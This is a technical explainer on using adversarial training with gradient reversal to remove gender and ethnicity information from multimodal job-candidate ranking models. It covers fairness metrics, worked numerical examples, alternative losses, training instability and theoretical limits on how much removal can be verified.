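# Adversarial removal of gender and ethnicity information from multimodal candidate-ranking models

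## How a ranking model learns gender and ethnicity it was never given

Adversarial removal trains a machine-learning model so that its internal description of a person carries as little information as possible about a protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. In hiring, a protected attribute is one on which the decision may not lawfully or fairly depend. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the model's internal description, while the model is trained to make that prediction fail. This is often done with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's training signal as it passes back to the model. Researchers have applied the method to models that rank job candidates from CVs, photographs, biographies and recorded interviews. The most important questions for anyone considering it are how much accuracy the model loses and whether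 the adversary's failure during training means that the information is gone.

The method answers a particular problem. Ranking models pick up gender and ethnicity even when nobody supplies them.

### From application to shortlist

Employers use ranking models in sourcing, to find and order people who might suit an opening, and sometimes in screening, to narrow a large pool to the people worth interviewing. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2025) reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. Vendors usually keep their models and training data private, so the pipeline is easiest to follow in an academic version, such as the one *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna et al., 2023) describes in full.

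The model takes in structured CV fields, a photograph and a biography. The CV fields supply seven numbers between 0 and 1, for education, experience, availability, a recommendation letter and three languages. ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained for face recognition, turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers, which an added layer compresses to 20. For the biography, a lookup table turns each word into 300 numbers, and a small recurrent network processes the sequence in both directions. A network that turns raw input into a list of numbers is called an encoder, and the list is called a representation, or embedding.

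The model then joins the face numbers, the text numbers and the CV fields into one list, a step called fusion, and passes the list through two more layers, of 40 and 20 units, to a single output between 0 and 1. A score near 1 marks a strong candidate. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average absolute error between its outputs and a set of past scores. The shortlist is the k candidates with the highest scores; Peña and colleagues took the top 1,000 of 4,800. Models for recorded video interviews have a similar structure, with encoders for facial expression, wording and tone of voice.

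### Why deleting the gender field is not enough

Those inputs do not include gender or ethnicity. The CVs came from FairCVdb, a dataset of synthetic profiles, so Peña and colleagues could score each candidate on merit alone and then create a second set of scores that penalised women. They trained the same network on each set, using identical inputs and a candidate pool with almost equal numbers of men and women. Men took 51.9% of the top 1,000 places when the network was trained on the merit scores and 72.9% when it was trained on the penalised scores.

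A ranking model learns gender and ethnicity partly through its encoders. A face encoder trained to tell people apart has to record how faces differ, and visible signs of sex and ancestry are a large part of that difference, so it picks up gender without being trained to detect it. Biographies also carry such information in names and pronouns. Scrubbing deletes these explicit markers before training but leaves other words that men and women use at different rates.

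Permitted features can also act as proxies for a protected attribute with which they correlate. Fabris and colleagues give voice timbre and physical appearance as proxies for gender in video, and names and spoken languages as proxies for a migration background in CVs. Deleting languages is an awkward remedy because a job may require them. After Peña and colleagues removed ethnicity from the face representation, classifiers could still recover it from the fused representation well above chance. They suspected that the CV fields were acting as proxies. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not report a test on the CV fields alone, and leftover traces of ethnicity in the face representation could account for some of the result.

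A ranking model trained on biased scores can reduce its error by inferring gender or ethnicity. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, all with merit t, but past scores give the men t and the women t − δ. A model with no information about gender must give everyone the same score, and any score between t − δ and t has an average absolute error of δ/2. Now suppose the model infers gender correctly for a fraction p of candidates and subtracts δ from the scores of those it classes as women. It errs by δ only when the inference is wrong, so its average error is (1 − p)δ, an improvement of (p − ½)δ. With a penalty of 0.2 and 90% correct inference, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Any inference more accurate than a coin toss reduces the error, and the training procedure will find it. If the scores are unbiased, δ is zero and inferring gender doesn't reduce the error.

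The models' internal representations fit this account. Peña and colleagues took the fused representation from each trained model and trained new classifiers to predict gender from it. The best classifier was right 65% of the time for the model trained on merit scores and 89.5% of the time for the model trained on penalised scores. Since only the scores differed, they must have caused the network to concentrate gender information already in its inputs.

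### Biased scores, different records, unequal accuracy

A lopsided shortlist can have causes other than biased scores, and removing the attribute does something different to each.

When scores are biased, as in the case just described, the target itself understates the merit of one group. There is plentiful evidence that human judgments do this. Fabris and colleagues cite experiments in which employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones, and in which US-based judges rated interviewees with standard American accents above those with international accents. Biased scores are the most favourable case for adversarial removal, because a model that cannot tell the groups apart cannot reproduce the penalty.

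The recorded features may also differ between groups even when the scores contain no errors. Women do more unpaid care work, so their CVs show more gaps. Workers who are harassed leave sooner, so their records show shorter tenure, and a model trained to find people who stay will rank them lower. Such records can be accurate and still reflect unfair treatment. Whether an employer may rely on them is a legal and ethical question that no training method can settle. Where a useful predictor overlaps with gender, removing the gender information also removes some of what makes the predictor useful, so accuracy measured against past scores will fall.

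Speech and vision tools are also less accurate for some groups. A candidate with a speech impairment may give short answers, and one with a sight impairment may seem to avoid eye contact. Fabris and colleagues note that interview models score both unfavourably. Noisy signals also keep candidates out of the top of a ranking, because a well-fitted model predicts a score close to the average when its information about someone is noisy. A group can therefore lose places even if the training scores do not penalise it and its members are equally qualified. Hiding group membership does not correct transcription errors.

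Peña and colleagues introduced bias into their data only through the scores. A good result on their benchmark is therefore evidence that a method can handle biased scores, but much weaker evidence that it can handle career gaps or misheard accents.

### The measures, on a pool of 100

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and the model shortlists the 30 who score above 0.7. Suppose also that we somehow know who the 30 best candidates are, and that 15 are men and 15 are women.

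| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.7 (shortlisted) | 20 | 10 |
| Score from 0.4 to 0.7 | 20 | 20 |
| Score below 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| Truly top candidates | 15 | 15 |
| Truly top candidates on the shortlist | 12 | 9 |

The model selects 20 of 50 men (40%) and 10 of 50 women (20%), so its selection ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.5. Papers also call this ratio p%. Peña and colleagues report 93% for their merit-trained model and 37% for the one trained on scores that penalised women.

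**Four-fifths rule.** Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a value below four-fifths for this ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The invented shortlist fails this test. With 30 places, it would need at least 14 women to pass (28% of women against 32% of men, a ratio of 0.875). The rule is crude in small pools, though, since 30 names drawn at random from these 100 would fail it about half the time.

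The rule's legal standing in the United States is also in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed to rescind its guidelines, and a regulatory agenda described in National Law Review projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Researchers use 0.8 as a benchmark and can continue to do so whatever happens to the regulation.

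**KL divergence.** The selection ratio depends on where the cut falls. If the employer shortlisted everyone above 0.4, the rates would be 80% and 60% and the ratio 0.75, with no change in the model. KL divergence compares the whole distributions of scores. For each score band, one takes the men's share, multiplies it by the logarithm of the men's share over the women's share, and adds up the results:

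0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.139

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. Peña and colleagues found 0.019 between men and women with merit scores and 0.320 with penalised scores. The number is hard to interpret by itself, and it does not show which group is worse off, since swapping the men's and women's columns in the table still gives 0.139. It also varies with the width of the bands, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

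The **recall gap** is the absolute difference between two groups' recall, the share of truly top candidates that the model shortlists. Here the model shortlists 12 of 15 top men (80%) and 9 of 15 top women (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021), a paper on classifiers in general, defines the same quantity as the true-positive-rate gap.

The weakness of this measure is that it requires knowing who the top candidates truly are. Outside synthetic data, the only list of them is usually the one that past raters drew up. If that list held 20 men and 10 women, and the model reproduced it exactly, recall would be 100% for both groups and the gap would be zero, even though the shortlist had a selection ratio of 0.5.

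To measure leakage, researchers freeze the finished model, extract its representations and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from them. Suppose a probe trained on other applicants classifies 82 of these 100 applicants correctly. Chance is 50%, so the representation leaks a good deal. In a pool of 80 men and 20 women, however, a probe that always answered "man" would score 80% with no information. Many hiring papers avoid this problem by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which in this example is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation.

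The measured leakage also depends on where the probe is placed. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* measures it both at the last hidden layer and at the output. In the invented pool, someone who saw only the score bands and guessed "man" for the top band, "woman" for the bottom one and at random for the middle would be right about 60% of the time. A probe on the hidden layer is right 82% of the time. A model can thus hold far more information about gender than its scores reveal. A probe's result is also only a lower bound, since a stronger classifier may recover more.

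### Process fairness and outcome fairness

Fabris and colleagues class leakage under process fairness, which concerns how a decision is made. In hiring research, this has mostly meant that nobody can predict the protected attribute from the information used. Selection ratios, score distributions and recall gaps describe outcome fairness, which concerns whether the groups fare alike. Adversarial training acts on the representation, so it can improve outcomes only indirectly, and less reliably than it might appear.

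A classifier could predict gender with 65% accuracy from the representation learned by Peña and colleagues' merit-trained model, yet the model selected men and women almost equally. So a model's selections can be fair even when its representation contains gender information, if the training scores are sound.

If the representation contains no information about gender (zero leakage), a score computed from it doesn't either, so selection rates must be equal across genders on average. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) derives from zero leakage both equal selection rates and, in the setting it studies, equal recall, but notes that reaching zero leakage is "far from trivial".

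Removing gender information from a representation does not generally guarantee equal recall. In the example of 100 applicants, suppose the model selects 15 men and 15 women from a perfectly clean representation, but its speech recogniser handles the women's voices so badly that the choice among them is close to random. The model might still find 12 of the 15 best men, but 15 random picks from the 50 women would find only four or five of the best 15. The selection ratio is 1 and leakage is zero, yet the recall gap has grown from 20 points to about 50. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves more broadly that no fixed representation can guarantee, for arbitrary tasks, a notion of fairness that depends on the correct labels.

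## How adversarial training removes an attribute

When past scores are biased, a ranking model can predict them better by inferring gender from its inputs. Adversarial training offsets this gain by changing the encoder's objective so that the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and the score head, the layers that turn the representation into a score. Training requires gender labels for at least some candidates, but the finished model can score people without them.

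### The objective

Training minimises two quantities at the same time:

- Encoder and score head: score loss − λ × adversary's loss
- Adversary: adversary's loss

The score loss measures how far the model's scores are from past scores. The adversary's loss measures its error in predicting gender, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the candidate's recorded gender (cross-entropy). In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, an adversary that always predicts 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The adversarial weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the encoder to raise the adversary's loss. At λ = 0, training produces an ordinary ranking model.

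Because the encoder raises the same loss that the adversary lowers, this is a min-max problem. Its solution is a saddle point, a set of weights at which neither the encoder nor the adversary can improve its own objective by changing alone. The objective has to include the score loss because, as Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, the encoder could otherwise defeat the adversary by giving every candidate the same representation.

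### One training step

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases, and a training step moves every weight slightly against its gradient. If it reached the encoder unchanged, the adversary's gradient would train the encoder to make gender easier to predict. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) prevents this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. A training step then runs as follows.

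1. The encoder turns a batch of candidates into representations, and the score head predicts their scores.
2. The gradient reversal layer passes the same representations on unchanged, and the adversary predicts each candidate's gender.
3. The training software computes both losses and works backwards. The score head's weights move to reduce the score loss, and the adversary's weights move to reduce the adversary's loss.
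4. When the adversary's gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The software adds the result to the gradient from the score head, and the encoder's weights move against the sum.

A single training step with a gradient reversal layer improves the adversary and also makes the attribute harder for it to predict. The layer has no weights of its own, and developers can add it to almost any network that trains by gradient descent.

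### A worked example

Suppose merit t has the same distribution among men and women, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Past scores add half a point for men and subtract half a point for women. With g = +1 for a man and g = −1 for a woman, the past score is t + 0.5g. The encoder describes each candidate by a single number,

z = t + wg,

and the score head outputs z as it stands. Training can change only w, the amount of gender in the representation. The adversary predicts g as u × z, so it also has one weight, u. Both losses are mean squared errors. The score loss works out at (w − 0.5)², and an adversary with no information, which always answers 0, has a loss of 1.

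Ordinary training gives w = 0.5 and reproduces the past scores exactly. The best adversary against that representation has u = 0.4 and a loss of 0.8. The score loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. The adversary's loss has a gradient of −0.64 with respect to w, which is negative because more gender information in the representation would make gender easier to predict. With λ = 1, the reversal layer changes this gradient to +0.64. The learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.1, so w moves from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.436.

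As w falls, the score loss starts to pull it back. Against an adversary that has fully adapted, whose loss is 1/(1 + w²), the two gradients balance where

0.5 − w = λw/(1 + w²)².

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in the representation (w) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Average score gap, men minus women | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Loss of the best adversary | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Candidates whose gender z reveals (chance is 50%) | 69% | 61% | 52% |
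| Selection ratio, top 30% shortlisted | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Typical error against past scores | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Typical error against merit | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

As λ rises, the values in the last two rows move in opposite directions. A developer who has only the past scores will see accuracy fall, even though the model is getting better at measuring merit.

No finite λ brings w to zero here. Near zero, reducing w further barely changes the adversary's loss but still increases the score loss, so a little gender information always remains. If the past scores had been unbiased, w would have settled at zero for every λ, and removing gender would not have increased the score loss.

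### Where λ goes, and who moves first

λ can be applied in two places, and the choice affects how fast the adversary learns. Ganin and Lempitsky put λ in the reversal layer, so it scales only the gradient passed to the encoder. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin and colleagues, 2015) puts λ on the adversary's loss and has the reversal layer multiply by −1. The encoder receives the same gradient either way, but in the second version the adversary's own updates also scale with λ. Under plain gradient descent, updates at λ = 0.1 are a tenth of their size at λ = 1, and the adversary can fall behind as the encoder changes. Ganin and colleagues avoid this in their large image experiments by fixing λ at 1 for the adversary's updates. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent size, largely cancel the effect.

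That paper's formula for the combined loss puts a minus sign in front of the adversary's term, even though the reversal layer already supplies one. Implemented as written, the formula would train the adversary to get worse and the encoder to help the adversary. The paper's update rules are correct, as is the combined formula in Ganin and Lempitsky's original paper.

Developers can also train without the reversal layer by updating the encoder on one batch and the adversary on the next. Edwards and Storkey used strict alternation by default. Alternating lets the developer choose how many steps the encoder and adversary each take, but it adds a setting to tune. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaced a three-stage alternating procedure with a single step through a reversal layer and reported the same level of performance on image segmentation.

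### From image recognition to fairness

The idea of training one network against another's predictions is older than its use in fairness. Edwards and Storkey trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 used it to learn representations whose elements do not predict one another.

Ganin and Lempitsky used adversarial training for domain adaptation, in which a classifier trained on one kind of labelled picture has to work on another kind that has no labels. Their adversary predicted which collection a picture came from. When the labelled digits were plain and the test digits sat on photographic backgrounds, the method raised accuracy from 57% to 81%. They hid the source of a picture only to improve accuracy, so remaining traces of it mattered only if they harmed recognition, whereas in hiring the remaining traces of gender or ethnicity are themselves the problem.

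Edwards and Storkey trained the adversary to predict a protected attribute instead of a picture's source. They predicted income from US census records while removing gender, and hospital readmission from patient records while removing race. On both datasets, their method balanced accuracy and equal outcomes better than an earlier clustering-based technique at most of the trade-offs they tried.

A later paper, *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017), examines how many labelled people the adversary needs. On the census data, 500 labelled examples, 1.5% of the training set, had a significant effect on fairness measures in most tests. This is encouraging for employers who know the gender or ethnicity of only some applicants, though a significant effect is well short of complete removal.

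Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, applied the adversary to the model's output instead of its representation. They also changed the update rule by subtracting from the score loss gradient the component that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that a step to improve accuracy cannot also lower the adversary's loss. In the worked example, w is the encoder's only weight, so this subtraction would remove the entire score gradient. With small enough steps, any positive λ would then drive w to zero, whereas ordinary gradient reversal stops at 0.27 or 0.05. A large network has many other directions in which it can still reduce the score loss.

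Zhang and colleagues also give a toy example of removal applied to a proxy. Their model predicts an outcome from a person's group, coded 0 or 1, and a feature that runs higher in group 1. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. Adversarial training gave the feature a weight of 0.6 and the group a weight of −0.6, which subtracts from the feature exactly the part that group membership explains. This correction requires the group as an input. A model given only the feature would have to ignore it to keep the adversary from predicting the group, and would lose all the useful information in it. A hiring model that may not take gender as an input is closer to this second case, although it may have other features that help it separate merit from gender.

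### When the adversary is reliably wrong

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss, which is highest when the adversary is confidently wrong. If the adversary gives every woman a 99% probability of being a man and every man a 99% probability of being a woman, its loss is 4.6, far above the 0.69 of an adversary with no information. Yet reversing its answers would identify every candidate's gender. An adversary that keeps learning will eventually make this reversal itself, but training may stop before then.

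A confusion loss removes the incentive by comparing the adversary's prediction with an even split instead of the recorded gender. If q is the probability that the adversary gives to the correct gender, the encoder minimises −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker used such a loss on image networks in 2018. Roy and Boddeti's 2019 maximum-entropy version has the same aim, but trains the encoder to maximise the entropy, or uncertainty, of the adversary's prediction.

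Another alternative, which Ganin and Lempitsky describe in an appendix, is to train the encoder on swapped labels so that the adversary classifies men as women and women as men. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes down the adversary's log-odds for the correct gender. A negative number means that the loss pushes them up.

| Probability given to the correct gender | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | Confusion loss |
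|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

Gradient reversal corrects the encoder least when the adversary is nearly certain and right, which is when the encoder most needs correcting, and most when the adversary is already wrong. Swapped labels fix the early weakness but still push the adversary toward confident error, and Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from them. Only the confusion loss is lowest when the adversary outputs 50%. However, an adversary too simple to detect anything also outputs 50%, so the loss can be low even when the attribute has not been removed.

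Kim and colleagues approached the problem through information theory in 2019, with a method called "learning not to learn". Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, adapted it to hiring. The encoder minimises the score loss plus λ times the mutual information between gender and the representation, which is the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about gender:

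I(gender; representation) = H(gender) − H(gender | representation).

The first term, the uncertainty about gender before seeing the representation, is fixed by the applicant pool. It is 1 bit when men and women are equally common. The encoder can therefore change only the second term, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation. Calculating this term requires the true probability of each gender given the representation, which is unknown, so an auxiliary classifier's predicted probabilities are used instead. If the classifier assigns 90% to one gender and 10% to the other for every candidate in such a balanced pool, the estimated remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the estimated mutual information is 0.53 bits.

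The mutual information term depends on how confident the classifier is, regardless of whether it is right, so the encoder gains nothing by making it confidently wrong. But an underconfident classifier makes the estimate too low. If it answers 60% to 40% where 90% to 10% would be justified, the estimated mutual information drops to 0.03 bits, and the representation appears to contain almost no information about the attribute. The method therefore still trains the classifier in a min-max game with the encoder.

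### Adversaries that see the true label

When the adversary receives only the representation, training penalises any gender information in it, which pushes the model towards equal selection rates. This can be too strict if qualified candidates are more common in one group, because an accurate model then has to select that group more often.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, therefore also give the adversary the true label, such as whether the candidate was qualified. The adversary can then always predict gender as well as the label allows, so the encoder benefits only from removing gender information that the label does not already provide. This targets equal error rates between genders among qualified candidates and among unqualified candidates, a criterion called equalised odds. Restricting the adversary to qualified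 candidates targets equal opportunity, which means equal recall between genders. Beutel and colleagues similarly varied which people the adversary was trained on. Training it only on high earners did most to equalise the model's accuracy between genders for high earners, and training it only on low earners did most for low earners.

In hiring, whether a label-conditional adversary works depends on where the label comes from. In the worked example, the only label is the past score, t + 0.5g, and ordinary training makes the representation identical to it. An adversary that already has the past score learns nothing more from this representation, so the penalty is zero and the whole bias remains, whatever the value of λ. Label-conditional adversaries suit cases where the groups' records differ and the labels are sound. They are unsuitable when the scores are biased, which is the case where adversarial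 removal is otherwise most useful.

### More than one adversary

An encoder only has to hide gender from the adversary it is trained against. Suppose the representation is z = t for men and z = 2t for women, so that women's values spread twice as widely around the same average of zero. A linear adversary can't detect the difference because the averages are equal, but a classifier that used the distance from zero would be right 66% of the time. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns more generally that a strong adversary may recover what a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) instead trained several adversaries at once and added a term that makes them rely on different features, so that the encoder can't defeat them all by erasing one clue.

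Adversarial training can also cover several attributes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) remove only gender, but they name two ways to extend their model, using either parallel adversaries or one adversary that predicts combined groups such as Black women. Parallel adversaries are simpler but can miss combinations. For example, with four equally large groups, a representation might consist of one number that is high for white men and Black women and low for Black men and white women. This number doesn't help predict gender or ethnicity separately, so both adversaries would stay at 50% accuracy. An adversary that predicted which of the four groups a candidate belongs to would be right half the time, twice the chance rate. However, each combined group has fewer members to learn from.

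Small groups make adversarial training harder even when only one attribute is being removed. In a pool of 80 men and 20 women, an adversary can achieve a fairly low loss by leaning towards "man" for everybody, and its gradient then carries little information about what distinguishes the women. Madras and colleagues average the adversary's error within each group before combining the groups, so the 20 women count as much as the 80 men. Beutel and colleagues instead trained the adversary on equal numbers of men and women. Compared with a sample that kept the original imbalance, this improved all their fairness measures and made results much more consistent across repeated runs. It also reduced accuracy more, as one would expect from a more effective adversary.

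### Before or after fusion

A model that combines a face, a biography and CV fields offers several places to attach an adversary.

Attaching an adversary to each branch cleans the face and text representations separately. The developer can then see which input reveals the attribute, and other systems can reuse the cleaned representations. But weak traces of the attribute can combine across inputs. If three inputs each reveal gender with 60% accuracy and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 65% of the time. Structured CV fields also often have no encoder of their own that an adversary could train. Either problem could explain why ethnicity was still recoverable after fusion in Peña and colleagues' 2023 study, which cleaned the face representation with a penalty called SensitiveNets.

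The 2025 model of Peña and colleagues doesn't use a photograph but has a similar gap. A language model whose weights stay fixed during training turns the biography into 768 numbers, and a further layer reduces them to 300. The adversary, which has a hidden layer of 20 units, works on those 300 numbers. The model adds the CV fields only later, so no adversary acts on any gender or ethnicity information they contain. The gap may do little harm in this dataset, where bias enters only through the scores, but it could matter a good deal with real CVs.

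Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys put the adversary after fusion. Two layers process the biography, two more process their output combined with the CV fields, and the score head and the adversary both use the result. The adversary can then detect proxies in the CV fields and patterns that appear only when inputs are combined. However, the shared layers can discard gender while the branches beneath them keep it. The model may then produce a fair shortlist even though its text representation would still leak gender to any other system that used it.

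Zhang and colleagues place the adversary at the output. Madras and colleagues compared this with placing it on the representation, using health records of patients grouped by whether they were over 70. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time. Probes trained to predict the age group from the representation reached 76.1% accuracy when the adversary had acted on the representation, and 78.7% when it had acted only on the output, the same as with no fairness training. An output adversary can equalise scores, which may be enough for a developer who will use only the scores, but in this test it removed no measurable age information from the representation.

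A fused model with both kinds of adversary would cover most of these gaps, but it would have more weights to tune and could become unstable in more ways. All these designs need labels for the protected attribute, except one used on recorded interviews, whose adversary predicts the candidate's face representation instead.

### Choosing λ

Values of λ from different papers are not comparable, because λ weights one loss relative to another. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys measure score loss as mean absolute error, which is mostly between 0.03 and 0.09 in their models, while their adversary's cross-entropy is about 0.69 at chance. If they used squared error for the score loss instead, λ = 1 would set a very different balance between the two losses.

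The simplest approach is to fix λ, as Peña and colleagues (2025) did at 0.1. Ganin and colleagues raised λ from 0 towards 1 during training so that an untrained adversary's noisy gradients would not disturb the encoder at the start. Their formula is 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. It rises fast, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. Others compare several values. For hate-speech detection, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, tested 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 and chose 0.5 based on validation results.

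Comparing values of λ requires a rule for how much accuracy to give up, which Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys make explicit. They search for the settings, including λ, that minimise the average absolute error plus α times the KL divergence between men's and women's scores. They run this search for a range of α values between 0 and 5, with 50 trials each. Of the best models from these searches, they keep those that no other beats on both error and KL divergence (the Pareto front). They then discard any whose error exceeds that of the α = 0 model by more than 30% for original biographies or 10% for scrubbed ones, and choose the remaining model with the lowest KL divergence.

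The procedure is transparent, but choosing the tolerance still requires judgment. As the two researchers acknowledge, the error measures distance from biased scores, so some increase is desirable. In the worked example, the shortlist passes the four-fifths rule only when the model departs from past scores by nearly half a standard deviation of merit. A strict tolerance would have excluded that model. The procedure also selects models by their scores alone, so it can choose one whose representation still contains gender information.

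Raising λ further doesn't always help. Edwards and Storkey found that the gap in outcomes fell roughly in line with increases in the adversary's relative weight up to a point, after which further increases had little effect.

### What unstable training looks like

An ordinary network's loss tends to fall during training. In adversarial training, each side's updates change the other's loss, so the two can keep shifting in response to each other indefinitely. This happens in the worked example at λ = 10 with a learning rate of 0.1, when λ scales only the reversed gradient.

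The first step takes w from 0.5 to −0.14, so the model now favours women slightly. The adversary still has u = 0.4 and predicts that high-scoring candidates are men. It is now wrong more often than right, and lowering w further improves the encoder's objective. After three steps w is −1.31. By then the adversary has begun to reverse its predictions, so w starts to rise, and after eight steps it is +1.49, a bias three times as large as the one in the past scores. The cycle then repeats. The oscillation dies out only if the learning rate is below about 0.09, roughly 1/(1 + λ), so stronger removal needs smaller steps.

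Real networks show milder versions of this problem. Madras and colleagues attributed some unevenness in their results to unstable training, and reported the median of seven runs for each setting. Edwards and Storkey note that the encoder gets only weak gradients if the adversary is too good, and uninformative ones if it is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary whenever its accuracy passed 90% and pausing the encoder whenever the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes improved results. For hiring, the lower threshold is questionable, because the encoder stops removing gender while the adversary may still be right almost 60% of the time.

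A single unusual candidate can also destabilize training by producing a very large gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes the usual remedy of capping the size of the adversary's gradient. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* damps the interaction between the encoder and the adversary for the same purpose.

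Adversarial training fails most dangerously when it appears to have worked. In the unstable example, the adversary's weight u has fallen to 0.02 after three steps, on its way from positive to negative. At that moment w is −1.31, and a probe would identify the gender of 90% of the candidates. Yet the adversary's loss is 1.05, very close to the 1.00 of an adversary with no information, so a developer watching the loss might conclude that gender had been removed.

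## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

In the unstable example, the adversary's loss looked like success only because the adversary was poor at that moment. If the adversary had been optimal, a loss at chance level would have meant that no gender information was left. The strongest guarantees for adversarial removal assume an optimal adversary, but a developer cannot confirm that a real one is optimal.

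### With a perfect adversary

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, analysed adversarial training under ideal conditions, with an adversary that can learn any function and trains until it reaches its optimum. For a given encoder, the best such adversary assigns each candidate the true probability of being a woman given the representation. Its average loss then equals H(gender | representation), the uncertainty about gender that remains after seeing the representation. The encoder is in effect minimising

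score loss − λ × H(gender | representation).

Uncertainty about gender after seeing the representation cannot exceed the uncertainty beforehand, and equals it only if the representation is independent of gender. The encoder is therefore most effective against the adversary when representations have the same distribution for men and women. The representations then leak no information about gender, so selection rates are equal on average at any cut-off.

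The score loss can stop the encoder from going that far. When gender helps to predict the scores, Xie and colleagues describe a "competing" equilibrium, in which λ determines how much gender information remains, as in the earlier worked example. They call the equilibrium "win-win" when gender doesn't help, because the encoder can then fully optimize both terms at any λ.

Madras and colleagues proved a version that covers partial removal. An adversary's score is the share of men it classifies correctly plus the share of women it classifies correctly, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. If a shortlist based on the representation includes 40% of the men and 20% of the women, an adversary could copy it by labelling everyone on the shortlist a man and everyone else a woman. It would classify 40% of the men and 80% of the women correctly, for a score of 0.4 + 0.8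 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the gap in selection rates. The best adversary scores at least as high as one that copies a shortlist, so its score is an upper bound on the gap for any shortlist based on the representation.

The cap limits the difference between selection rates, but the four-fifths rule concerns their ratio. Suppose the best adversary's rating is 0.05 and the pool has equal numbers of men and women. A shortlist of 30% of the pool could at worst include 32.5% of one group and 27.5% of the other, a ratio of 0.85. A shortlist of 5% could include 7.5% and 2.5%, a ratio of 0.33. Employers who shortlist a small share of applicants therefore need much more complete removal to guarantee that they meet the rule.

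Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved a similar cap in terms of mutual information in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. Limiting the information that a representation carries about gender limits the selection gap of any decision rule that uses it. But the limit has to be very low, because in a balanced pool 0.029 bits is enough to allow a gap of 20 percentage points. Stating a candidate's gender outright takes a full bit.

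### Why a beaten adversary proves so little

Let L be the average cross-entropy loss of one particular adversary. It has two parts:

L = H(gender | representation) + D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of each gender and the adversary's predictions. D is zero for the perfect adversary and positive for any other. Since mutual information is H(gender) − H(gender | representation), it follows that

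I(gender; representation) = H(gender) − L + D ≥ H(gender) − L.

A developer can measure H(gender) − L but not D, so the adversary provides only a lower bound on leakage. In a balanced pool, an adversary that always outputs 50% has a loss equal to H(gender), which makes the bound zero even if the first column of the representation contains each candidate's gender. An adversary that predicts gender well on fresh applicants therefore proves that the representation leaks, but one that fails does not set an upper bound on the leakage.

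Training can widen the gap between the bound and the truth. The encoder is trained to raise L, which it can do by raising either H(gender | representation) or D. Raising H removes gender information, while raising D only puts it in a form the current adversary cannot use, yet equal increases in either raise L by the same amount. Gupta and colleagues point out that the gap can be arbitrarily large when the adversary comes from a restricted family, as every real network does. They add that most methods train the adversary for only one or a few steps between encoder updates.

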